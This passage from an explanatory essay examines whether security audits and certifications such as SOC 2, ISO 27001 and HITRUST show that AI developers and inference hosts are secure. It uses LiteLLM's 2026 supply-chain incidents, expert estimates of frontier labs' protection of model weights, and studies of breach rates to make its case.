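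**Expert estimates.** In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few might have started on parts of SL4 and that some were much lower. If she was right, most could stop opportunistic professionals but not yet reliably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Thiergart works with security staff across the industry, but she stressed that this was her own estimate and that the information wasn't public. The estimate is also 18 months old, and developers may have improved considerably since.

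Developers' accounts of incidents are sometimes more informative than certificates. For example, OpenAI disclosed that two employees' devices had not yet received a security setting, which identified a specific control and where it was missing. But a company can disclose only the incidents it has noticed, and it chooses many of the details it reports.

### Does a passed audit mean that a system is secure?

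A customer who reads that a supplier has passed an audit may conclude that its systems are secure. The conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The audit covered every system through which an attacker could do serious harm.
2. Those systems are still in the condition that the auditor found them in.
3. The auditor was competent and free to report failures.
4. A system that meets the requirements can withstand the attackers it is likely to face.

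LiteLLM's history is a test of the first three. When attackers published malicious versions of its software in March 2026, the company's website listed SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM said three weaknesses had made the damage worse: a shared build environment, long-lived release credentials in environment variables, and the scanner without a fixed version. All three were in the process that builds and releases the software, so an audit that covered only LiteLLM's hosted service could have missed them.

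The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) includes checks for fixed dependency versions, signed images, and whether earlier SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports covered AI-specific risks. Scope matters just as much when auditing the security of weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, so an audit of the data center alone would have missed those copies.

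The October attack illustrates the second premise. LiteLLM had already completed its recertification, and its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* states that an independent auditor validated it. *What we are changing after October 21* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) acknowledges that the company's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious release on that date. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule for releases, so an auditor who tested the rule in the summer could have found it working.

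A continuous check could have reported the change within hours if it had covered the approval rule. But timing doesn't explain the whole failure, because even a quarterly review of credentials could have caught the exposed key that let the attacker in.

The third premise is difficult for outsiders to judge because companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. TechCrunch reported that Delve, a compliance company, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. That March, Delve responded to an anonymous post about its practices by denying that it issued "fake" SOC 2 reports. It said that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and that customers can choose their own auditors. The dispute explains why LiteLLM promised to find independent auditors for its next reports, though it doesn't prove that the earlier ones were wrong. The AICPA expects accountants to be independent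 in fact and in appearance. A customer can at least check who signed the report, whether that firm also helped to design the controls, and whether it recorded any failures.

The fourth premise depends on the requirements themselves. A host can fully comply with a Linux baseline and still have a GPU driver with a serious unknown flaw. Few general schemes specify which attackers an operator should be able to stop. A company might pass SOC 2 with controls that are reasonable against ordinary criminals but would not stop a state trying to steal its model weights.

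A customer can conclude from an audit report only that the hosts in scope met certain criteria during a certain period, as far as the auditor's tests could determine. This is still valuable when the criteria are specific. Evidence from every host that no container ran as root during the past six months rules out a common way for attackers to gain more control, while a statement that the supplier "follows best practices" rules out much less.

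### Do compliant organizations have fewer breaches?

HITRUST cites the low breach rate among organizations it certifies as evidence that its program works. According to its 2024 Trust Report, 0.64 percent of them reported a breach over two years. However, HITRUST sells the certification, and the figure has no comparison group. If similar organizations without a certificate also report few breaches, certification may make little difference.

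The British government says that organizations with Cyber Essentials controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims than those without them, but organizations that choose to get certified may already take security more seriously. The same problem affects an analysis by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023), which compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that applied secure baseline settings to servers and operating systems were about six times less likely to have an incident. This result is useful because it covers a specific control rather than a certificate, though it relies on what companies said about themselves.

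*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) matched US hospitals that attested to meeting a federal standard for electronic health records with similar hospitals that had not attested, then compared how breaches changed in each group. The standard included protecting patients' data. Breaches by outsiders fell in the short term, but the improvement didn't continue in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no measurable effect on deliberate breaches by insiders.

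The hospital study suggests that compliance can reduce some kinds of breaches for a time, but hospitals differ greatly from companies that run language models. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for inference hosts. Comparing frontier developers would be difficult because there are few of them and a theft of weights might never become known.
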